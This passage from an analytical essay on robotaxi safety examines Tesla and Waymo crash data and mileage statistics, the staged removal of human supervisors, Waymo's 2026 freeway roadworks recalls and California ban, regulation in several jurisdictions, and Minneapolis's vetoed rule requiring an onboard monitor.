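Tesla's other choices also make its safety record look better or worse. The company includes crashes in which a remote operator was helping or driving, which is right, because passengers are exposed to the operator's mistakes too. It leaves out the San Francisco Bay Area, where the law still requires a safety driver, according to TecnoAndroid's *Robotaxi Tesla* (2026). AutoGuide's *NHTSA Reports 8 Tesla Cybercab Crashes, Including One At High Speed* (2026) reports that none of the crashes in the federal robotaxi data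 happened on a highway, but also that Tesla keeps its commercial rides to slower streets, so the absence of highway crashes doesn't show that a highway service would be safe.

#### The federal crash reports

Companies must report far smaller collisions to NHTSA than the ones Tesla highlights. By November 2026 the federal data contained 43 Tesla robotaxi crashes. Motorhead counts 19 with a safety monitor on board and 24 without. One of those 24 put someone in the hospital and is probably the case Tesla excluded. AutoGuide puts the median speed before the crash at 1 mph.

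Tesla's mileage announcements suggest that its driverless cars are crashing less often per mile, although Motorhead argues that crashes are growing faster than miles. The driverless cars had nine crashes from May to July, nine in August and six in September. Teslarati's *Tesla crosses major Unsupervised Self-Driving milestone* (2026) reports a total of 380,000 driverless miles by late July and a million by September 3, and Motorhead gives nearly two million by the end of September. That works out to roughly 24 crashes per million miles in the first period, 15 in the second and 6 in the third. The crash and mileage periods don't line up exactly, and a change in where the cars drive could explain part of the fall.

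For minor crashes, a comparison with human drivers can depend more on the choice of human benchmark than on the crash data. Fortune (2026) reported in February that Tesla's robotaxis, mostly with monitors on board, had crashed 14 times in about 800,000 miles. This was four times the human rate by one benchmark and eight times by another. Neither ratio shows how dangerous the cars are, because a robotaxi company has to report a scrape at 1 mph and people seldom do. The reports can also be wrong at first. EVwire lists a robotaxi that hit a metal chain at 6 mph. Tesla initially reported that an airbag had deployed, and later corrected this.

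On December 2 Tesla announced 10 million autonomous miles. Kothari notes in *Tesla Robotaxis Have Surpassed 10 Million Autonomous Miles* that it was unclear whether these include supervised miles. The live counter was at 3.6 million driverless miles on October 25, so the fleet would have had to more than double its pace to reach 10 million without supervised miles. Supervised miles shouldn't be included when applying the rule of three, because a monitor may have prevented the crashes we want to count.

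### Waymo's comparison with human drivers

Waymo has driven enough miles to compare crash rates instead of relying on counts of zero. Its published figures cover 271.3 million miles without a human driver through June 2026, all on surface streets, and include crashes regardless of who was at fault.

| Crashes per million miles | Waymo | Human benchmark | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any injury | 0.67 | 3.77 | −82% |
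| Airbag in any vehicle | 0.29 | 1.61 | −82% |
| Serious injury or death | 0.01 | 0.21 | −95% |

The human figures come from police reports in the same areas, adjusted for where in each city Waymo drives. Waymo also assumes that people fail to report 32% of injury crashes. This assumption is the easiest to dispute, but without it the human rate would be 2.56, and Waymo's would still be 74% lower.

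A robotaxi fleet's crash rate should also be compared with the national rate of crashed vehicles, not of crashes, because the company counts each of its own vehicles that crashes. In 2022 the United States had 1.9 police-reported crashes per million miles but 3.3 crashed vehicles, because most crashes involve more than one. Using the lower figure makes a fleet look about 1.8 times as bad relative to human drivers as it is.

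The benchmark includes drunk drivers and old cars, so it may be too easy to beat. Waymo partly addresses this with a study of insurance claims over 25 million miles, in which its cars had 92% fewer injury claims than the general population of drivers and 90% fewer than people driving recent models. A benchmark of sober, attentive drivers would be more demanding, but nobody knows how many miles such people drive.

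Together, these results are strong evidence that Waymo's cars don't need a safety driver on city streets. They don't show that the cars can operate without any human help, because remote agents were available throughout. The crash rates reflect the combined performance of the car and its remote staff, and Waymo publishes nothing that would separate their contributions.

Crash rates also leave out failures that don't involve a collision. *Why Crash Rate Only Tells Half of the AV Safety Story* (Yarin and Anand, 2026), written by two people who worked on safety at the ride-hailing company Lyft, lists blocked ambulances, stranded riders and cars that stall in a power cut. In its first nine months in Austin, Waymo called 911 nearly 99 times for passengers who had passed out or couldn't get out. A human driver would have dealt with some of those cases without an emergency crew.

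### Why deaths take so much longer

In 2023 about 1.26 people died for every 100 million miles driven in the United States. By the rule of three, a fleet must drive about 240 million miles without a death before we can be 95% confident that its rate is no higher. In late October, Tesla's cars were covering about half a million driverless miles a week. At that pace, Tesla would need more than eight years.

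Waymo has passed 240 million miles, but its cars have been involved in at least one fatal crash. In January 2025, a speeding driver in San Francisco hit several stopped vehicles, including an empty Waymo, and killed someone in another car. If we count every such crash, whoever caused it, one death raises the required distance to about 376 million miles and two raise it to 500 million. Waymo says it doesn't yet have enough miles to draw a conclusion about deaths.

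The national average is also a crude target. It includes rural highways, to which Waymo's city figures barely apply, and it counts people killed instead of vehicles involved. Local rates for the same kinds of road would be fairer, but comparing against them would still take a very large number of miles.

Waymo has tried to avoid the wait by reconstructing fatal crashes from Chandler, Arizona, in simulation and replacing one of the drivers with its software. The software avoided every crash when it replaced the driver who had initiated the crash, and 82% when it replaced the other driver. This is useful evidence about mistakes people make, but it doesn't cover fatal crashes that only a machine would cause, since those aren't in the records of human driving.

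### New software, old miles

All of these calculations treat the fleet as a single, unchanging driver, but developers keep retraining the software, so one version's clean record may not hold for the next. Tesla's next major release, version 15, has roughly ten times as many parameters as earlier ones, according to Teslarati, so it may fail in places where the old software never did.

Miles driven by older versions still provide some evidence about a new one, because it usually keeps the same sensors and much of the same behavior. How much evidence they provide depends on how much has changed, which is hard to quantify. Waymo pools the miles from all its releases and argues that dividing them would leave too few for a reliable result. Pooling is reasonable for judging the service as a whole, but it can hide a bad update.

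Suppose Waymo released new software every six weeks. At four million miles a week, each version would drive 24 million miles. We would expect about 16 injury crashes, so a version that doubled the rate would stand out. But only about 0.3 crashes with serious injuries would be expected, and even if an update doubled that rate, the most likely number of such crashes would still be zero.

Some regressions don't cause crashes. The August 2025 release that made Waymo's cars pass stopped school buses caused no known collisions, and people noticed the problem because a school district had cameras. TecnoAndroid reports that NHTSA is looking into claims that Tesla's robotaxis drove too fast near schools, also without a collision.

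Developers therefore need tests they can repeat on every version before release. The tests only work if the software hasn't trained on them. In 2020 Waymo declined to score its newest software on the 2019 takeovers, because it had already benefited from them and the result could have misled readers. Simulation also has gaps, and *Waymo's Safety Methodologies and Safety Readiness Determinations* (2020) argues that neither simulation nor real driving is enough by itself to decide that a car is ready.

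### What to measure instead

No single number can settle whether a person is still needed, but a company could learn a good deal from a handful of them.

| Measure | How to count it | What can distort it |
|---|---|---|
| Interventions by severity | Necessary takeovers per 1,000 miles, checked by simulation | Watchers who miss mistakes |
| Requests for help | Requests per mile, and time spent stopped while waiting | Cars that guess instead of asking |
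| Wrong human answers | Errors on planted requests with known answers | Test cases that are easier than real ones |
| Held-out tests | Share of difficult scenes passed, none of them used in training | Scenes that leak into the training data |
| Regressions | Scenes the old version passed and the new one fails | Averages that hide them |

Wrong answers matter because the human is also a source of risk. If a fleet drives four million miles a week and asks for help every 100 miles, it sends 40,000 requests. If agents get 2% of them wrong and the ADS catches 95% of those errors, the cars still act on 40 wrong answers every week. Once the software's error rate is low enough, asking a person would make the car less safe, and a company can find that point only by measuring both the software's errors and the agents'.

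Evaluators should count regressions separately because a net improvement can hide them. Ren and colleagues tested a retrained model on 587 takeover scenes, and it passed 63 more than the deployed model. It could have fixed 63 failures and introduced none, or fixed 100 and introduced 37. A model with 37 new failures might still be worth releasing, but someone should watch those scenes first.

A company should also set its limits, and the mileage at which it will check them, before the driving starts. If it checks every week and removes the watcher after the first good result, it will eventually get a good result by chance.

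## Withdrawing the human in stages

Once a company has set its limits, it usually moves the human supervisor farther from the brake in stages. It starts with a safety driver, then moves to a safety monitor in another seat, then to someone in a following car, then to a remote worker who watches one car all the time, and finally to a pool of staff who answer requests. Companies often skip a stage or use several at once in different cities.

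### What each step should require

The criteria below follow from what each watcher can still do.

| Who remains | Evidence that should permit it | What should reverse it |
|---|---|---|
| Safety driver | The car passes simulation and closed-track tests, and the driver can always override it | A serious mistake that the driver caught late or missed |
| Safety monitor with a stop button | In reviewed takeovers, stopping would always have been enough | One case in which the car needed steering |
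| Following car | The same evidence as for an empty car | A crash the car caused, or a near miss nobody can explain |
| Remote watcher, one per car | As above, plus a connection that holds on every route | Lost connections, or dangers the watcher saw too late |
| Remote help on request | Watchers find almost no serious mistakes that the car failed to ask about | Mistakes that outsiders notice first, or a growing queue |

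A person following the robotaxi in another car with a radio stop button does little to prevent collisions, because they react no faster than a monitor on board and see less of the road ahead. They are useful after a flat tire or a stall. The decisive step for collision risk comes earlier, when the last person who can brake leaves the robotaxi.

Supervised driving can't directly show how the car would do alone, because when the person takes over, no one sees what would have happened otherwise. Simulation can partly fill this gap, but direct evidence comes only after the person has left, so a company should start with only a few cars. Suppose human drivers have 3.25 injury crashes per million miles and the software, unknown to its developers, is five times worse. Ten cars that each drive 100 miles a day would have an injury crash about every two months, while a thousand would have more than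 one a day.

But ten cars gather evidence slowly. They would need two and a half years to drive 920,000 miles, the distance they must cover without an injury to show with 95% confidence that their injury rate is no higher than that of human drivers. A company can instead enlarge the fleet in steps, waiting at each size until a fault that bad would probably have shown up.

The last step, replacing constant remote monitoring with help on request, depends on whether the car can detect when it needs help. If monitors follow 10,000 trips and find no serious mistake that the car failed to report, the true rate is probably below 3 in 10,000. At half a million trips a week, roughly Waymo's volume, there could still be up to 150 unreported serious mistakes a week.

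Returning to an earlier stage should take less evidence than moving to the next one, because putting drivers back needlessly costs some extra wages, while leaving the seat empty too long may kill someone. A company therefore shouldn't wait until a rise in incidents is statistically convincing. A second incident of the same kind after a repair is reason enough to put drivers back in cars on the roads where it happened.

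### Tesla takes the monitors out

Tesla opened its Austin service in June 2025 with human monitors on board. It began offering some rides without them in January 2026, apparently with employees following in other cars. As late as August, *Tesla's Robotaxi fleet might finally be driving around Austin unsupervised* (Bonk, 2026) could report only that the fleet appeared to be running without supervision. Outsiders shouldn't have to guess, because a crash rate means little unless we know who was in the car.

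The stages also overlapped, because a company can be at different stages with different cars and on different roads at the same time. According to Teslarati's *Tesla Cybercab without steering wheel and pedals expands public rides to Dallas* (2026), Tesla had been running Model Ys without supervision in Dallas since April, months before the Austin fleet seemed to have lost its last monitors. In California, every Tesla ride-hailing car still has a human safety driver. The state therefore classes the service with chauffeured cars, according to Teslarati's *Tesla, Zoox, Waymo get clear path for robotaxi airport pickups in California* (2026). Tesla does not yet have the permits for a driverless service there. Texas requires state authorization for a driverless service, but it does not require a set number of miles with a safety driver first.

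In early September 2026, Tesla began offering public rides in Austin in the Cybercab, a two-seat car with no steering wheel or pedals. It added Dallas on November 19. NHTSA opened an investigation into the Cybercab one day after the Austin launch, according to the Los Angeles Times' *California DMV bars Waymo from driving on freeways*.

If a Model Y starts making mistakes, Tesla can put a safety driver in it the next morning, a fallback that Waymo needed in November. In a Cybercab, the most Tesla can add is a monitor with a stop button, who takes up one of the two seats. Tesla could also keep the cars off certain roads, watch them remotely or park them. By mid-November, Cybercabs made up about half of Tesla's registered driverless cars in Texas (773 of 1,507), though not all of them were necessarily carrying riders.

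### Waymo goes back to the driver's seat

Waymo opened driverless rides to the public in the Phoenix suburbs in October 2020 but kept people in its cars on freeways for much longer. The San Francisco Standard's *Waymo, newly unleashed on freeways, causes chaos on 101 ramp* (2024) describes a jam that this restriction helped cause. A Waymo returning to its depot met a closed road, and its only other route was the freeway, which it could not use without a human driver. It pulled over inside the coned-off area. Other vehicles followed it in, including five more Waymos, and staff took up to half an hour to clear the lanes.

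Waymo began offering passengers driverless freeway rides in the San Francisco Bay Area, Los Angeles and Phoenix in November 2025. In 2026 it tried three times to keep its cars out of closed lanes and roadworks, but some of its cars still drove into them after each attempt.

| Incidents | Waymo's response | What followed |
|---|---|---|
| April 11 and 19: six entries past ramp closure signs in Phoenix | Temporary freeway limits, then better information about closures | Seven entries between cones in the Bay Area on May 18 |
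| May 18 | Freeway pause, then new software from June 16 | Eight closed-lane incidents from October 1 to November 6 |
| October and early November | Narrower operating conditions from November 6 | Three more entries on November 9 |

NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026) describes the spring incidents and includes Waymo's explanation of its recall of 3,871 cars. The software had either failed to recognize the roadworks or given too much weight to avoiding other freeway hazards. The update made it better at recognizing roadworks, gave them higher priority among hazards, and slowed the car whenever it might be in them. Waymo also arranged for more remote assistance if a car still entered roadworks. Waymo began to resume freeway driving on June 25, before the update had reached every car, and reports of the return appeared in July.

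The autumn figures are in Rivers (2026), *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day*. Infobae's *Waymo retira 4.500 robotaxis en EE. UU* (2026) reports that the November 9 entries came three days after Waymo changed its operating conditions to reduce its cars' exposure to freeway closures. Waymo reported no collisions or injuries in the 11 autumn incidents.

On November 11, California's DMV barred Waymo's driverless cars from the state's freeways as an "imminent hazard to public safety", according to *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents* (Potter, 2026). The department cited two incidents. On November 5, three Waymos entered an active closure on Route 101 near Burlingame. The next day, another tried to pass highway patrol cars that were deliberately slowing traffic on Interstate 280, and an officer swerved in front of it to slow it down.

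Waymo then stopped driverless freeway trips in all its markets. CBS News' *California DMV blocks Waymo robotaxis from freeways after construction zone incidents* quotes the company as saying it will continue freeway testing with specialists behind the wheel. On November 19, Waymo filed a recall of all 4,488 of its cars, with no final remedy yet.

Going all the way back to a safety driver makes sense for this fault. If a car doesn't recognize roadworks, they are unlikely to trigger a request to a remote agent. A monitor with only a stop button could halt the car, but perhaps in a live 65 mph lane or among the road crew, whereas a safety driver can see the cones and steer away.

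The DMV was also right not to wait for an injury. Waymo's figure of 95% fewer serious crashes than human drivers comes from surface streets, so we can infer little from it about how the cars behave near pedestrians on freeways. In WFTV's *Waymo suspends all driverless taxi rides on US freeways* (2026), Philip Koopman welcomes the firmer approach but notes that it hurts Waymo's business, because airport trips are a large part of it and depend on freeways.

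### Why the repairs didn't hold

Each repair addressed incidents that had already happened. In April the cars missed signs at closed ramps, so Waymo improved its information about closures. In May the cars drove between the cones from an adjacent lane. Waymo attributes the autumn incidents to "unusual circumstances", according to The Straits Times' *Waymo recalls self-driving cars over closed freeway lanes, manual traffic control*. A person who understands that the crew needs the lane kept clear can apply that to an unfamiliar layout, but software that has learned from a handful of closures may have learned only what those closures looked like.

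The 13 spring entries also provide less evidence than their number suggests. They happened on only three days, and the seven on May 18 were all in one region. Cars with the same software tend to make the same mistake at the same cones, so those seven entries may teach developers little more than one would. A software fault can send every passing robotaxi into a closure until someone intervenes, whereas one human driver's mistake doesn't cause the next driver's. After the first entry, a company should therefore keep its cars off that road while it works out the cause.

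Repairing one fault can also cause another by changing which rules take priority. In May the software gave other hazards too much priority over roadworks. In the 2025 school bus fault, it put making way for priority vehicles ahead of staying stopped. Giving roadworks a higher priority could make a car brake too hard for cones left on the shoulder, and a test that used only recorded closures would miss this.

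The June update may have prevented many entries into roadworks and still left too many. The filing counts the cars that entered but not those that correctly stayed out, so outsiders can't calculate the failure rate before and after the update. The cars' exposure to roadworks was also changing, since Waymo extended freeway service to Austin in September.

The November 6 change failed because keeping cars away from closures works only if the company knows where the closures are, and road crews move cones during the night. The company can enforce a ban on all freeways with only a map. When a repair has failed twice, the restriction that is easiest to enforce seems the better choice, even if it prevents more trips.

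For its next return to freeways, Waymo could count closures instead of miles, because most freeway miles contain no roadworks. If specialists ride past 300 closures and never have to stop a car from entering one, the failure rate is probably below 1% per closure. If the fleet met 1,000 closures a week, a rate just under 1% could still mean up to ten entries a week, so Waymo would need several thousand closures without an intervention, or many good simulated ones, before the specialists left. Some of the test closures should come from cities and layouts the software has never trained on.

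The second November recall is a more hopeful example of learning from real driving. A Waymo was following a police officer's hand signals at an intersection when something briefly blocked its view of the officer, and a collision followed. Waymo finished the software update on November 6, before it filed the recall. It is not yet known whether the repair works for other officers and obstructions.

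### Who must be able to step in

Governments differ on where the responsible person must be, and several rules leave that open.

| Rules | Who must be able to step in, and from where | What the company must report or record |
|---|---|---|
| California DMV | A test driver in the driver's seat at first, then qualified remote staff; first responders can use a manual override | Crashes, miles, system failures, immobilized cars and hard braking |
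| California utilities commission | A human driver in its "drivered" programs, nobody on board in its driverless ones | Passenger safety plans and trip data |
| US federal rules | Nobody in particular | Crashes and safety defects |
| Britain's Automated Vehicles Act 2024 | A person in the vehicle or, if there is none, a licensed operator | Safety information for the regulator |
| UN Regulation 157 | A driver in the seat, when the car asks | Takeover requests and the driver's response, on an onboard recorder |
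| China's 2023 transport guidelines | A person on board, or a remote safety officer for driverless taxis in approved areas | Live operating data, and at least 90 seconds before a crash or failure |

#### California

California requires a company to test with a safety driver, then without one, before it can apply for commercial deployment, according to California DMV's *New Autonomous Vehicle Regulations Strengthen Oversight and Enforcement, Authorize Trucks and Transit* (2026). Each phase requires 50,000 miles of testing, or 500,000 for heavy trucks. A January draft, California DMV's *Article 3.7. Testing of Autonomous Vehicles* (2026), defines a test driver as someone in the driver's seat who can take over immediately, which would exclude a monitor in the passenger seat.

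The mileage requirement is a weak test by itself. Software with ten times the human rate of injury crashes would have about a one in five chance of driving 50,000 miles without one. Judging whether the system is safe therefore depends mostly on the safety case, a structured argument with evidence that the system poses no unreasonable risk. Inside Global Tech notes that the rules don't define "unreasonable risk", although the DMV can revoke a permit on that basis.

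The rules also set licensing and training standards for remote workers, and the California DMV applies them to commercial service as well as testing. The draft lets a remote assistant advise the car, give it a new goal or tell it to reach a minimal risk condition.

Some people outside the company can now intervene too. Local emergency officials can declare an area off limits, and the company must direct its cars to leave within two minutes. It must also answer first responders within 30 seconds, a rule that clearly responds to the long waits on hold during the San Francisco power cut. But answering quickly doesn't move the car, so the DMV should also look at how long cars stay in the way afterward.

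The California Public Utilities Commission (CPUC) regulates the passenger service. After the DMV approved a larger operating area for Waymo, the company had to submit a new passenger safety plan, as Waymo's *Advice Letter 0004* (2026) shows. On December 3, 2026, the CPUC extended public disclosure of when and where the cars may operate to more of its permit programs, over the companies' objections. It also decided that if it suspends a permit only because the DMV suspended its own, the DMV's reinstatement can be enough to restore the CPUC permit, unless there is a separate passenger safety problem. This avoids reviewing the same fault twice, but makes the quality of the DMV's review more important.

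#### Federal proposals

Federal regulators can force recalls and demand crash reports, but no federal rule requires anyone to watch a driverless car. Senator Edward J. Markey's office argues that using remote workers raises serious safety, privacy and national security concerns, and its inquiry found large differences in the workers' licenses and signal delays.

Two of Markey's bills would tighten the rules for self-driving cars. The Stay in Your Lane Act would require manufacturers to define an operational design domain, the conditions in which their vehicles are designed to drive, and keep the vehicles within it. This would suit the freeway problem well if the definition covers temporary closures. The AV Safety Data Act would expand reporting to cover miles driven and unplanned stops. Neither bill would require a person to be back in the car. The SELF DRIVE Act of 2026, a House bill, would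 as introduced require a safety case and limit states' power to set their own performance rules. This could weaken California's staged permits before anything equally detailed replaces them.

#### Britain, the UN and China

Under Britain's act, a vehicle doesn't count as driving itself if a person is monitoring it in order to intervene immediately. In the first stages in the table above, the safety driver therefore has the same legal responsibilities as an ordinary driver. Once the government authorizes a system, a trip may have a "user-in-charge", who sits in the vehicle, must respond to takeover requests, and is not liable for how the vehicle drives before then. If a trip has no such person, a licensed operator is responsible for detecting and dealing with problems. Withholding safety information from the regulator can be a crime. The government has planned to put the full act into effect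 in the second half of 2027.

UN Regulation 157 covers Level 3 lane-keeping systems, and since a 2022 amendment it has allowed them to operate at up to 130 km/h. If the driver doesn't respond to a takeover request within about ten seconds, the car brings itself to a stop. UN drafters have since written a broader regulation for automated driving systems. This regulation relies on safety cases, audits and reports from cars in service. It covers vehicle approval, so whether someone has to sit in the vehicle still depends on each country's traffic law.

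China's guidelines are the strictest of these on staffing, allowing at most three driverless taxis per remote safety officer. This limit is easy to inspect, but it doesn't reward companies for software that needs less help. It might work better as a starting point that regulators relax as a company shows that its cars' waits for an answer are short.

### Should someone have to sit in the car?

On October 1, 2026, the Minneapolis City Council voted 7–6 to require a human monitor in every driverless ride-hailing car. FOX 9's *Minneapolis approves requiring person inside driverless vehicles* reports that the monitor would have to hold a driver's license, have immediate access to the steering, brakes and accelerator, and be paid at least the minimum wage. Mayor Jacob Frey vetoed the ordinance the next day. CBS News' *Minneapolis City Council fails to override mayor's veto on driverless vehicle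 ordinance* reports that an override attempt two weeks later got seven of the nine votes it needed, so the requirement did not become law.

Supporters wanted to protect ride-hailing drivers' jobs as well as the public. Jalopnik's *Minneapolis Proposes Requiring A Human Behind The Wheel In Waymos* lists blocked emergency crews, passed school buses and a Waymo that drove through the middle of a police stop, and argues that a human driver would have avoided many such errors. Elliot Slade, a passenger in one of the May freeway incidents, gave this argument some support when he told CBS News that he saw construction signs, flashing lights and police in the distance while the car sped up. Drivers also help in ways that software can't, such as carrying groceries for an elderly passenger.

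Minneapolis Mayor Jacob Frey vetoed a driverless rideshare ordinance that Waymo called a de facto ban. He wrote that some riders prefer a car with no driver (CBS News, *Minneapolis Mayor Jacob Frey vetoes driverless rideshare ordinance*). Disabled residents had testified that drivers canceled their rides because of a wheelchair or service animal, and others had raised concerns about sexual assault. Frey also complained that the ordinance did not address emergency response, traffic enforcement or insurance.

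The safety argument for a human monitor is weakest for collisions. Waymo's cars are involved in an injury crash about once every 1.5 million miles. A monitor who spends 1,500 hours a year on the road at 25 mph would wait about 40 years for one, and few people could stay alert for it. Many of those crashes are another driver's fault. A monitor would help more with blocked streets, closed roads and confused passengers. These problems come up more often and usually leave time to think, but a local crew that drives out to stopped cars could handle some of them.

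At $16 an hour, roughly the city's minimum wage, and two trips an hour, a monitor adds $8 to the cost of every trip. A remote agent on the same wage who covers 43 cars, as at Waymo, adds about 19 cents. The "de facto ban" label therefore seems fair for any company that hopes to charge less than an ordinary taxi.

The ordinance would have preserved jobs by keeping people at a task that people do badly and that can leave them with the blame when the software fails. A fee on driverless rides could pay for retraining or income support without requiring anyone to watch the road all day. Robin Wonsley, the council member behind the ordinance, said before the override vote that she would propose another measure focused on drivers' jobs if the override failed, according to FOX 9's *St. Paul council authorizes driverless vehicle study, Minneapolis tries to override veto*. Neighboring St. Paul chose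 to study driverless vehicles first.

The case for requiring a person temporarily is stronger. A city could require safety drivers during a company's first winter, when snow hides lane markings, or after a regulator has suspended part of the service. The company would know in advance what evidence would end the requirement. Cars without a steering wheel could not meet the requirement, so the company would have to keep them off the city's roads for the first winter or show that they are safe in another snowy place.
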